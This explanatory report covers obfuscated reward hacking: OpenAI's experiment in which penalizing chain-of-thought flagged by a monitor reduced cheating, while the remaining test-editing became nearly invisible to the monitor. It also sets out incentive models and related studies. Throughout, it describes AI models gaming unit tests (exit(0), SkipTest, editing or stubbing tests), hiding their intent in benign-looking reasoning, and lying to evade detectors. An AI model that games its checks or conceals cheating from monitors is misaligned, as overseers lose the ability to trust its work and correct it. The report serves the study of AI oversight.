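# Obfuscated Reward Hacking: What Happens When Training Penalizes Reasoning That a Monitor Flags

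## How are reasoning models trained, and why put a monitor in the reward?

In obfuscated reward hacking, an AI model keeps cheating but its written reasoning no longer reveals it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes an experiment at OpenAI that produced this behavior. The researchers trained a model on coding tasks and withheld the reward whenever a second model, reading the first one's reasoning, flagged an attempt to cheat. The trained model cheated less than one trained without the penalty, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and late in training the second model detected almost none of the cheating.

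### Outcome reward and the chain of thought

A large language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. A reasoning model has learned in this way to write out reasoning, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it acts or answers.

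When a program can check the result, the simplest choice is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. In OpenAI's coding tasks, the model receives a software repository in which some unit tests fail. A unit test is a small program that checks whether a piece of code works correctly. The model alternates between reasoning, viewing files and editing files, and earns the reward if all the tests pass at the end.

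Since the reward comes at the end and the work takes many steps, training has to pass credit backwards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, give the usual objective: at each step i, choose the action that maximizes the expected value of

rᵢ + γ·rᵢ₊₁ + γ²·rᵢ₊₂ + …

up to the last step, where rᵢ is the reward at step i and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The optimization horizon is how many of those later rewards count. With γ near 1, training reinforces a step that earns nothing by itself, so long as the step makes a later reward more likely. With γ at 0 the training is "myopic", and only the step's own reward matters.

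Passing tests is a stand-in for working software, but code can pass its tests without working. Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designer did not want. Baker and colleagues give an example from the training of a frontier model, the most advanced OpenAI had at the time. The model wrote in its reasoning that the tests checked only a certain function, that a genuine solution would be "Hard", and that it could "fudge" the problem by making a function named verify always return true. That change passes the tests but leaves the feature unbuilt.

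The model wrote its plan in plain English partly because nothing in the reward discouraged it. The grader only runs the tests, so a line like "Let's hack" in the chain of thought (a real line from the same training run) doesn't lower the reward. Baker and colleagues point out that outcome reward puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought to do anything except help produce a well-rewarded output.

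The other part of the explanation is pretraining on human text. Suppose the model can either hack the tests or write a genuine fix. Once it has written that the task seems hard and that it might skip some tests, the hack becomes the more natural continuation, so P(hack | CoT) > P(genuine fix | CoT). If the hack then earns the reward, training reinforces both the hack and the words that led to it.

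This is an argument for why reasoning is often readable, but it doesn't guarantee that it will be. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a given property of a model's behavior from what the monitor sees. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) breaks part of it into legibility (can a human follow the text?) and coverage (does the text contain all the reasoning the model needed for its output?). Outcome reward doesn't directly score either property.

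In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small models, of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, only on task accuracy and format, and tracked their monitorability. Their score multiplies the share of positive cases a monitor flags by the share of negative cases it correctly leaves unflagged. Training on mathematics raised the score by up to 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but the score then fell 0.04 below that peak over the next 500. Training on a broad mixture of tasks raised it by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) concludes more generally that ordinary task objectives don't necessarily preserve distinctions that only a monitor needs. So the openness that OpenAI observed looks like a by-product of training that depends on the training data.

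### Judging the steps instead of the result

Before 2025, researchers mostly attributed the danger to outcome reward and proposed looking at the reasoning as the remedy. Outcome supervision gives feedback on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step that leads to it.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) makes the safety case for supervising a system's process instead of its outcomes. Nobody can write down an objective such as "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so developers use proxies that cannot fully distinguish what seems good from what is good. As systems improve, they optimize these proxies harder, and a strong enough system will eventually corrupt a sensor or an institution if that is the easier way to score well. Supervising process relies instead on the kind of understanding engineers had of the James Webb telescope, which they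 expected to work before anyone had seen it work because they understood each module and the plan that joined them. Ought called this "safety by construction", since a system built and judged this way has no outcome measure to game.

Two experiments then gave the idea numbers. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, worked at DeepMind with grade-school word problems. One version of their model learned to imitate human-written solutions step by step. Another learned by reinforcement on any solution that reached the right number. The two gave wrong final answers about equally often, 22.3% and 23.5% of the time. But among the problems with correct answers, the share containing at least one faulty step was 11.4% for the first and 19.8% for the second. (These figures are noisy. The 19.8% becomes 7.9% if both annotators have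 to agree on the error and 31.7% if one is enough.)

The same paper makes an argument about tampering that is directly relevant to what OpenAI later tried. An assistant rewarded for total user satisfaction may learn to nudge users toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action by itself, a later shift in their preferences adds nothing to the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not favor such nudging. Uesato and colleagues also considered keeping the outcome reward, watching for tampering and penalizing it, but they objected that this "only scales to tampering we can detect".

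In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a much stronger model and harder mathematics. Human labelers marked about 800,000 solution steps as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. A reward model trained on those labels picked a correct solution from many candidates for 78% of problems from the MATH test set. On recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues called process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards reasoning that people endorse. They also reported a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method performed better.

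Two limits of this work matter in hindsight. First, Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to rank solutions from a fixed generator. They deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the generator, so no model in that study trained against the judge of its steps. Second, the work was on mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer, so rewarding good steps and rewarding correct answers usually favor the same solutions. In a coding environment with a loophole, the bad step earns the reward. Uesato and colleagues warned that undesirable behavior could help reach highly rated outcomes in other domains, and OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the post that accompanied the Lightman paper, left open whether the results would hold beyond math. A learned judge of steps can also be gamed, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*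 (2026) notes. Bowen Baker, a co-author of the Lightman paper, later ran the OpenAI experiments on penalizing reasoning.

"Process supervision" covers several arrangements. In one, which this report calls step approval, the developer rewards each step based on an overseer's judgment of that step, not on its observed consequences. Farquhar and colleagues insist on excluding those consequences. If a developer labels a step as good because the attempt later succeeded, the feedback still depends on the outcome, even though it is given step by step, and it rewards any hack that produced that outcome. Under step approval, the overseer must predict whether the step will be useful.

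A developer can also combine the two sources in a mixed reward, which adds step approval, or a penalty for flagged reasoning, to an outcome reward. Ought expected most real systems to fall between purely process-based and purely outcome-based training. It thought that if systems were largely process-based with small amounts of outcome-based optimization, "we're likely in good shape".

### What the monitor caught

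Having people label each reasoning step is expensive. A cheaper option is a CoT monitor, a second language model that reads the chain of thought, with or without the actions, and flags signs of misbehavior. OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a frontier model during training. GPT-4o was an ordinary chat model with no special training for monitoring, and it was weaker at programming than the model it monitored. The prompt presented the model's attempt as a student's work and asked whether the student had edited the unit tests, skipped them, passed them without the correct functionality, or hardcoded part of the program. GPT-4o then wrote a short report and chose between "did hack" and "did not". This was the first prompt the team tried.

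During the run, the model found two hacks that worked in nearly every training environment. One called exit(0), exploiting a bug that let the program quit before all the tests ran. The other raised an exception, SkipTest, from code outside the testing framework, so the tests were never evaluated. Baker and colleagues used these two hacks to compare a monitor given everything, including the model's reasoning, with one given only the tool calls and final outputs.

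Recall is the share of true cases a monitor flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are true cases.

| Monitor | What it saw | Recall, exit(0) | Recall, SkipTest | Recall, both | Precision (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Actions and outputs only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Reasoning, actions and outputs | 17% | 6% | 12% | 83% |

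To score the monitors, Baker and colleagues needed to know which attempts had really cheated. Once they knew what the two hacks looked like, they searched the code from the whole run for matching strings. Their recall figures are therefore fairly solid for these two hacks, but they didn't measure recall for any others. They report finding few hacks that the monitor had missed, but call this anecdotal. They also found such monitors less effective against simpler tricks, such as trigger phrases that fool a reward model.

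The precision figures are less reliable, because the monitor was looking for any kind of cheating while the string search detected only two. If the monitor correctly flagged a third kind, it was counted as a false alarm. The monitor did flag other kinds, including one attempt in which the model decompiled a reference solution left in the task by mistake, and another in which it built a fake local copy of the pandas data library and replaced 19 other files with stubs. The gap between 77% and 81% is therefore weak evidence of which monitor raised more false alarms. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a study of six reasoning models, found that monitors frequently flagged benign reasoning, which would penalize honest work if flags reduced the reward.

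GPT-4o-mini's 12% may reflect trouble with long prompts and instructions more than an inability to detect cheating, because the small model often failed to output a label at all. GPT-4o's misses look fixable. In the two that Baker and colleagues print, the monitor identified the suspicious behavior but then dismissed it, once because the attempt also contained some correct work.

The gap between 95% and 60% came from access to the reasoning, since the monitoring model and its instructions were the same in both cases. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a gap in the same direction for small open models, whose final answers sometimes left out an explanation that the reasoning still contained. The gap may well grow as models write more code. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a plain-language account of the work,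 gives the example of a bug planted somewhere in 10,000 new lines. It could be very hard to find from the code alone, and much easier if the model mentioned it in its reasoning.

### From flag to penalty

During the frontier run, people investigated what the monitor flagged and patched the holes in the training environments. The rate of each of the two big hacks then fell sharply. But every new hole takes human effort to find and patch, and Baker and colleagues doubted that manual monitoring could keep up as models' actions grew more complex.

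A monitor penalty, meaning any reduction in the training reward triggered by a monitor's flag, including setting the reward to zero, seemed to offer an automatic way to discourage reward hacking. A developer who already runs a monitor needs little else to add the penalty, and it also applies to hacks that nobody has yet thought to patch. A developer can also penalize only the final answer or the actions, without showing the chain of thought to the grader or scoring it, which is called output-only supervision. By the reasoning of 2022 and 2023, a monitor penalty even seemed like a step toward safety, because it added some judgment of the process to a reward based only on outcomes.

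When a model is trained on outcomes alone, certain sentences in its reasoning accompany cheating, and a monitor can recognize them more easily than the cheating itself. Penalizing those sentences could make the model cheat less, change only what it writes while it cheats as much as before, or do some of both. Baker and colleagues designed their experiment to find out which of these happens.

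## What happened when OpenAI penalized flagged reasoning?

Researchers need a way to count cheating without relying on the monitor to tell whether a penalty reduces cheating or only reduces mentions of it in the model's reasoning. During the frontier run, Baker and colleagues had no such count until they knew what the two big hacks looked like and could search the code for them. They therefore chose an environment for the penalty experiment with a hack that is easy to perform and detect.

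### The task, the hack and the monitor

This experiment used a different model from the frontier model in the monitoring study. The task was similar, but the model could also edit the failing tests, although it was instructed not to. Editing a test is one of the simplest hacks in programming. A unit test usually contains a line that compares the program's result with the correct one. If the model replaces that line with a statement that does nothing, the test passes even if the program's result is wrong. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a Substack commentary on the paper, calls the task a "honeypot".

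An attempt counts as cheating here if the model changes the tests it was told to leave alone and passes them because of that change rather than because its code works. The definition is narrow so that a program can check it, but it leaves out other ways to cheat. A model that hardcodes the expected answers, writing them straight into its program, never touches the tests, so its attempt would count as honest. If the penalty moved some attempts from test editing to hardcoding, measured cheating would fall without the model becoming more honest. That is a possibility rather than a finding, but "not cheating" in the results below is best read as "not cheating by editing the tests".

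The monitor was again GPT-4o. It had read the whole attempt in the frontier run, but here it saw only the chain of thought, without the file edits, commands or final output. OpenAI did this to study supervision of the reasoning in isolation, and concedes that the model could hack in this way only because the monitor could not see its actions.

### What exactly earned the reward

Baker and colleagues trained two models. The baseline model earned its reward by passing the tests. The second model, which I'll call the penalized model, had to pass the tests and also avoid triggering the monitor. Its reward was

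R = T × (1 − M)

where T is 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they don't, and M is 1 if the monitor flags the chain of thought and 0 if it doesn't.

| Tests pass | Monitor flags the reasoning | Baseline reward | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The two rewards differ only in the second row. Neither depends directly on whether the model cheated, so a genuine fix and an edited test with innocent-looking reasoning both earn 1. With the penalty, an honest fix that the monitor flags by mistake earns 0. A cheat that the monitor catches also earns 0, the same as an honest attempt that fails. The next section explains how this affects how much the model risks by trying a hack.

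The reward also applies to the trajectory, which is the complete attempt from the first line of reasoning to the last edit. The monitor gives one verdict on all the reasoning, and the model receives a single reward. If an incriminating sentence appears at step 3 of 20, the whole attempt gets no reward, including any sensible debugging at steps 4 to 20. Training can isolate the sentences that led to the penalty only by comparing many attempts, some flagged and some not.

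In this report's terms, OpenAI used a mixed reward with a monitor penalty but no step approval. The monitor looked for signs of one kind of misconduct. It didn't judge whether any step was a good idea, and nobody scored steps individually. Even so, people often describe the result as one about supervising steps. In *openai detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader calls the intervention "process supervision". The experiment is direct evidence about a monitor penalty in a mixed reward. It would take further argument to show whether a judge who scores every step would produce the same behavior.

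### Less cheating, and a monitor that missed what was left

The penalty partly worked. The penalized model cheated less than the baseline model and produced more solutions that passed the tests without cheating. Baker and colleagues describe the effect early in training, at low levels of optimization, as a strict improvement, with a more capable model and no more reward hacking than the baseline.

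With more training, the penalized model began to cheat too. By the end it was editing tests at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall had fallen to nearly zero. The baseline model cheated more, but its reasoning showed the cheating, and the same monitor caught almost all of it.

OpenAI's summary says that penalizing "bad thoughts" does not stop "the majority of misbehavior", which suggests that more than half of it survived. *The Most Forbidden Technique* notes that the curves also show both models getting worse at solving tasks honestly after a while. This is unsurprising for the baseline, since editing a test earns as much reward as fixing the code and takes less work. The penalized model's early improvement in honest solutions partly wore off as its cheating increased.

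The penalty reduced total cheating but increased undetected cheating. In a hypothetical example, the baseline model cheats in 600 of 1,000 attempts and the monitor catches 570, while the penalized model cheats in 350 of 1,000 and the monitor catches 3. Cheating falls by about 40%, but undetected cheating rises from 30 attempts to 347. Because flags fall by more than 99%, a developer who watched only the flags would conclude that the problem had almost disappeared.

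Baker and colleagues knew the model was still hacking because they had chosen a hack they could count without the monitor. They say that such a count may be impossible to construct in practice, and that without it they could not have known the model was misaligned. I think this is the most worrying part of the result, because if the penalty had simply failed, the flags would have remained and people would have kept looking for the cause.

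### What the reasoning looked like

OpenAI published one sample from each model. The baseline model's short reasoning states that a certain function will skip all the tests, gives the code and proposes adding it to a configuration file. The model then makes that edit.

The penalized model's sample is longer and reads like ordinary debugging. The model says it sees nothing problematic, works out which part of the program changes a counter that should stay at zero, and reaches a plausible diagnosis. In the last line, it proposes either fixing the program or having the "test adapted to behavior". It then removes the check from the test and leaves a comment about adjusting the expectation. The text thus briefly mentions the edit as an alternative to a real fix, but does not present it as cheating.

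Baker and colleagues describe the general pattern as benign-looking reasoning followed by hacks that the model did not explicitly reason about. Another section discusses whether this amounts to "hiding" an intention, as OpenAI calls it. One reader in the LessWrong discussion at first suspected that the penalized model was encoding its real reasoning in innocent-looking text (steganography), because the sample was longer, hard to follow, and contained the odd word "depurate". After someone pointed out that the hack is so simple that a model can probably carry it out without any written reasoning, he reread the text. He found it coherent, and hard to parse mainly because he didn't know the program, and he withdrew most of his suspicion.

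The two samples illustrate the pattern, but the evidence for it is the monitor's recall over the whole run. OpenAI chose both samples, apparently from different tasks, so they don't show what each model would have written about the same problem.

### Filtering instead of training

A developer can also use a monitor without putting it in the reward. In rejection sampling, the monitor reads the model's reasoning on each attempt, and the developer discards any attempt it flags and asks for another. Baker and colleagues compared this with the penalty, allowing up to 32 samples per task. The baseline model is a good candidate for this filter because no one has trained it to satisfy the monitor and its reasoning still reveals its cheating.

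Both methods combine the test results with the monitor's verdict. A penalty uses the verdict to change the model, with an effect that builds up over training, while a filter only uses it to select among attempts the model would have made anyway.

Putting the monitor in the reward gave the early gain already described, but about 25% of the way into training, cheating among the accepted attempts began to rise. During a middle stretch of training, filtering the baseline model's attempts seems to yield more honest solutions than the penalty does, given a suitable number of samples. The length of that stretch probably depends on the environment, though, and a developer would have to guess it in advance. After a lot of training, filtering did not help much either.

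A filter can weaken even when the monitor is good. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that on some task a model cheats and gets flagged in 90% of its attempts, cheats without a flag in 2%, and works honestly in 8%. After the filter removes the flagged attempts, a fifth of those the developer accepts are cheats that the monitor missed. The chance that all 32 attempts are flagged is 0.9³², or about 3%. If outcome training continues until the model cheats and gets flagged 99% of the time, that chance rises to about 72%, and on most such tasks the developer has nothing to accept. A filter works only if the model produces honest work at least occasionally, and training on outcomes in an environment with an easy hack gradually removes that work.

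Filtering leaves the baseline model's reasoning informative, an advantage that success rates don't measure. If the filter rejects 32 attempts in a row, the developer learns that something is wrong with the task or the model. The penalized model would pass the same check even when it had edited the tests.

### How stylized was the experiment?

The penalty experiment was less realistic than the monitoring study, but because both appeared in the same paper, it is easy to assume they were equally realistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, was pleased that OpenAI had shown the effect "in a real-world setting too!" That description fits the monitoring study much better.

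| | Monitoring the frontier run | Penalty experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A frontier reasoning model in the class of o1 or o3-mini | Not a frontier model |
| Hacks | Whatever the model found | Editing the tests, which the setup made easy |
| Monitor saw | Reasoning, actions and outputs | Reasoning only |
| Monitor's verdict changed the reward | No | Yes |

The choice of model is probably the least important difference. People disagree about whether the trained model should count as a frontier model, and it's hard to see why a stronger one would be worse at leaving out a sentence that reveals the hack. A stronger model could hack less if it finds the intended task easy, because it may learn to do the task properly before it finds the hack. Larger models do sometimes cheat less for this reason, but the model in the frontier run kept finding new exploits.

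The simplicity of the hack matters more. The hack had to be simple for researchers to count it reliably, and the experiment would have shown nothing without a reliable count. But a simple hack is also easy for a model to perform without mentioning it, because replacing one line in a test file requires no plan. A model probably has to write down several steps to decompile a reference solution and reconstruct the answer from it, as the frontier model once did, and a monitor may see those steps. If a model cannot perform a hack without reasoning about it in text, a monitor penalty may suppress the hack itself.

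How often the model tries the hack also matters. It can learn to hack without mentioning it in its reasoning only if it sometimes does so and earns the reward. If the hack is hard to find, most early attempts will openly mention it, the penalty will discourage them, and the model may stop trying before it ever hacks without mentioning it. The experiment was close to the worst case in this respect, because the hack was an easy test edit, which gave training thousands of chances to find the unmentioned version.

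I think the strongest reason for caution is that the monitor wasn't shown the file edits. If it had been, GPT-4o would very likely have caught nearly all the test editing, regardless of the model's reasoning. The penalty would then have removed the reward for the hack itself, and the model would have gained nothing from innocent reasoning. The main result might well have disappeared. In practice, developers would normally show the monitor everything, as OpenAI did in the frontier run.

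However, seeing the actions arguably helps a monitor only as far as they reveal the hack. If a penalty makes the reasoning uninformative about cheating, a monitor that reads both the reasoning and the actions will be about as good as one that reads the actions alone. Judging roughly from the frontier run, GPT-4o's recall on the two big hacks would then drop from 95% toward 60%. It might drop further, because the 60% came from a model that wasn't rewarded for making its actions look innocent, as it would be under a penalty based on both reasoning and actions.

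Both sides accept that a monitor with full access would have caught this particular hack. They also agree that hidden cheating should appear where a capable model can exploit a hack easily and the actions don't reveal it. They disagree about how common those conditions are in real training, which the penalty experiment doesn't measure. An experiment to measure this would need a stronger model, harder hacks and a monitor that sees the actions. It would also need some other way to count the cheating, which is difficult for hacks that don't show in the actions.

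### What the result supports

The penalty reduced cheating and increased honest work, but short accounts of the experiment tend to omit this. *The Most Forbidden Technique* says that too much pressure on the reasoning "doesn't make the hacking go away" and only removes the ability to detect it. It is literally true that the hacking did not go away, but a reader could easily conclude that the penalty had no effect on behavior. If a developer only wanted as many honest solutions as possible from this environment, the results would weakly favor training against the monitor.

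In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, predicted something closer to the actual result, in a passage that the same commentary quotes. He wrote that optimizing against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. OpenAI's penalized model showed both effects. The experiment also showed that, at least in this environment, the benefit came first and the loss of detection came later.

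With hindsight, a developer would have stopped training before the second effect took over, but OpenAI considers this too risky to rely on. It accepts that light pressure can produce models that perform better and are better aligned, but advises "extreme caution" even then, because it will be hard to measure when a model begins to hide its intent. It advises against strong supervision of the reasoning in frontier models altogether. The argument holds even if the penalty doesn't make cheating worse, because the number of flags would fall whether the model was cheating less or hiding its intent, so the developer couldn't tell when the gain had ended.

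Researchers have since drawn the lesson with varying confidence. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, wrote that anyone who trains against a static monitor "will likely get an obfuscated reward hacker". *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) says only that a chain-of-thought monitor in the reward "can induce" such hacking. Taken alone, this experiment better supports the weaker claim, because Baker and colleagues showed the effect under favorable conditions, with one kind of task, one kind of hack and a monitor that could not see what the model did. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, also quoted in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, cautioned that leaving the reasoning alone is not a complete solution either, because a sufficiently smart deceptive model could still choose not to reveal its deception there.

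The experiment also gives little indication of how much pressure is too much. *The Most Forbidden Technique* calls it "a remarkably small amount", but developers can't convert a quarter of the way through one training run into an amount for a different model, task or reward. Baker and colleagues call this a critical area for future research. The question mattered for their own work because people had patched the holes that the monitor found during the frontier run. This might itself push a model very slightly toward hacks that the monitor can't find, although Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of it.

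In 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had accidentally let graders see the chain of thought in some of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, against its own policy. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The exposure was much weaker than the 2025 penalty. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored only 1.5% of the attempts and had not been told to look for bad thoughts.

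This would be reassuring if production training were about as large as the experiments. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, saw an early draft of OpenAI's analysis and then wrote a review. Its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis but explains why the comparison is difficult. Suppose the grader reacted to the reasoning in only 0.1% of the attempts it scored, or about 0.015% of all attempts. Production reinforcement learning may be so extensive that even this small fraction would exceed the training applied in almost any study of how quickly monitorability declines. Different properties of the reasoning may also change at different speeds. A model might keep describing its hacks as openly as before but stop mentioning something that came up only rarely, and a general monitorability score would barely change.

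## Why does training find hidden cheating instead of honest work?

OpenAI's penalized model earned its reward whenever it passed the tests and the monitor raised no flag. Honest work can meet that condition, but so can cheating that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. How strongly training reinforces each approach depends on how often the model tries it and how often those attempts earn the reward. This incentive can produce both the early improvement and the later reversal.

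### Three ways to attempt a task

Suppose a model can attempt a coding task in three ways: it can work honestly, cheat openly by editing a test and saying so in its chain of thought, or cheat without mentioning it, which I'll call unspoken cheating. If the monitor's flags are independent of whether the attempt passes, the expected reward is the chance of passing multiplied by the chance of avoiding a flag.

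| Strategy | Chance of passing | Chance of a flag | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 20% | 3% | 0.20 × 0.97 = 0.194 |
| Open cheating | 95% | 95% | 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 |
| Unspoken cheating | 90% | 5% | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 |

Without the penalty, open cheating would earn an average reward of 0.95 and honest work 0.20. With the penalty, honest work earns about four times as much as open cheating, as the developer intended. But cheating that the reasoning doesn't mention earns more than four times as much as honest work.

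### Why the improvement comes first

A common training algorithm for reasoning models, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A simple stand-in for this is to let each strategy's share of the attempts change at the rate

share × (expected reward − mean reward)

where the mean is taken over all attempts.

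Suppose the model starts with 30% honest work, 69% open cheating and 1% unspoken cheating, which gives a mean reward of about 0.10. Honest work earns a reward 0.094 above the mean and makes up 30% of attempts, so its share grows at a rate of 0.30 × 0.094, or 0.028. Unspoken cheating earns 0.755 above the mean but makes up only 1% of attempts, so its share grows at a rate of 0.0076. Honest work therefore gains share almost four times as fast at first. Relative to its current share, though, unspoken cheating grows eight times as fast, and this advantage compounds.

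Applying the rule continuously gives these shares, with time in arbitrary units:

| Time | Honest work | Open cheating | Unspoken cheating | Share of all cheating that the monitor flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 94% |
| 2 | 35% | 60% | 4% | 89% |
| 4 | 36% | 47% | 17% | 71% |
| 6 | 27% | 26% | 47% | 37% |
| 8 | 12% | 9% | 79% | 14% |
| 10 | 4% | 2% | 94% | 7% |

Honest work peaks at about 37% of attempts, shortly before time 4. It starts to decline once the mean reward rises above 0.194, because an honest attempt then earns less than average. Unspoken cheating causes this decline, though it makes up only 11% of attempts when the decline begins. Meanwhile, the share of attempts that the monitor flags falls from about two thirds to 7%, with no visible break when honest work starts to decline.

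This pattern resembles the early gain and later reversal in OpenAI's experiment. The reward, the monitor and the growth rule stay the same throughout the example, so the reversal doesn't require anything new to happen late in training.

The example ends with more cheating than OpenAI saw, since OpenAI's penalized model still cheated less than the baseline. One reason may be that real training also makes a model better at the task, while the example keeps the pass rate for honest work at 20%. Real tasks also vary in difficulty, so honest work may still get the highest reward on some of them.

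### How large would the penalty have to be?

The obvious response is to punish flagged attempts more heavily. Suppose the reward is 1 for passing, minus a penalty λ whenever the monitor flags the attempt:

reward = pass − λ × flag

A flagged attempt now loses λ whether or not it passes. With the same pass and flag rates as before, the expected rewards are:

| λ | Honest work | Open cheating | Unspoken cheating |
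|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.185 | 0.475 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 10 | −0.10 | −8.55 | 0.40 |
| 20 | −0.40 | −18.05 | −0.10 |
| 40 | −1.00 | −37.05 | −1.10 |

Open cheating gets less reward than honest work once the penalty λ exceeds about 0.82. Unspoken cheating gets more reward than honest work until λ reaches 35, when one flag cancels the reward from 35 passed tasks. Between those values, the penalty removes the cheating that the monitor can see, but training still favors unspoken cheating over honest work.

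The value of 35 is the difference in pass rates divided by the difference in flag rates, (0.90 − 0.20) / (0.05 − 0.03). If the monitor flagged 4% of unspoken cheating instead of 5%, λ would have to exceed 70. If it flagged 3%, the same rate as honest work, no penalty would be large enough. Below 3%, a larger penalty would lower the reward for honest work more than for unspoken cheating.

Better detection helps much more. A monitor that flagged 60% of unspoken cheating would need a λ of only about 1.2.

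### Why average accuracy can mislead

A monitor's recall before training is an average over the kinds of cheating the model produces at that point. Training can shift the model toward the kinds the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues point out that when any monitor has imperfect recall, the bad behavior that survives is adversarial to the monitor. They add that reinforcement learning, unlike filtering, can change the proportions of good and bad behavior among the unflagged attempts, depending on which is easier to learn and earns more reward.

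The effect is large in an experiment on lying. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They set the reward at 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie, and trained a second model to predict preferences based on these values. The second model then supplied the reward for GRPO.

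If the detector caught every kind of lie equally often, with recall r, the average reward for a lie would be 2(1 − r) − r, or 2 − 3r. Honesty would earn a higher reward than lying once the detector caught more than a third of lies. At 70% recall, the average reward would be −0.1 for a lie and 1 for the truth. Yet with recall below roughly 75%, the trained models lied more than 85% of the time, and their lies almost always evaded the detector used in training.

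With higher recall, GRPO produced mostly honest models, even though an undetected lie still received twice the reward of a truthful answer. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the reward model had seen too few undetected lies to learn this difference. A more powerful reward model generally led to more lying at the same recall. The honest result is therefore less reassuring, because it seems to have depended partly on the reward model failing to learn that undetected lies received more reward.

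In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) separated a monitor's accuracy from its predictability. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems where it could overwrite the function that ran the tests. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors judged its answers or its activations. For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The model couldn't learn to exploit the simulated monitors' mistakes because those mistakes followed no pattern.

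The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. The reward helps explain why the 90% monitor worked. Code that compiled earned 0.5, passing the tests earned another 3, and a flag subtracted 3. A hack, flagged 90% of the time, therefore earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt, with a 35% chance of passing and a 10% chance of being flagged, earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. With the same reward values and success rate, hacking would earn more than honest work if the monitor's accuracy fell below about 83%.

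Real monitors have blind spots, so some ways of cheating are less likely to be flagged than others. For instance, the model learned to add explanations after code that overwrote the tests, which made the judge more likely to miss the hack. If a monitor's errors were random, every way of cheating would be equally likely to be flagged, and unspoken cheating would not be a separate strategy.

### Did OpenAI make cheating too cheap?

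Under OpenAI's reward, caught cheating and honest failure both earned 0, so the model lost nothing by cheating on a task it could not solve. One objection to the experiment is that a developer who wanted to deter cheating would score caught cheating below honest failure, and the model might then never learn to hide its cheating.

The example supports the first part of this claim. If honest work never passes, it earns 0 under OpenAI's reward, while open cheating earns 0.0475 even though the monitor flags it 95% of the time. Open cheating therefore earns more on any task where honest work passes less than about 5% of the time. With the additive penalty, a λ just above 1 makes open cheating earn less than honest work that never passes.

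A harsh penalty could also eliminate cheating before the model discovers the unspoken kind. Suppose that one cheating attempt in 1,000 happens to leave the hack out of the reasoning. If a harsh penalty eliminates cheating after 200 attempts, the chance that at least one of them was unspoken is about 18%. If a mild penalty allows 5,000 attempts, the chance is over 99%. The growth rule used earlier cannot show this difference because it assumes that unspoken cheating already makes up 1% of attempts.

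Experiments that vary the penalty partly support the objection. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B on programming problems. The reward was 1 for passing, minus λ times a score between 0 and 1 from a monitor that read the model's activations while it wrote code. Without a penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions cheated, depending on the training setup. A penalty of λ = 0.5 had almost no effect (81%). With λ = 1, the share fell to 30%, and with λ = 2 or 10 it was between 1% and 5%. Honest passing solutions rose from 5–8% of attempts without a penalty to 27–32% with these larger penalties.

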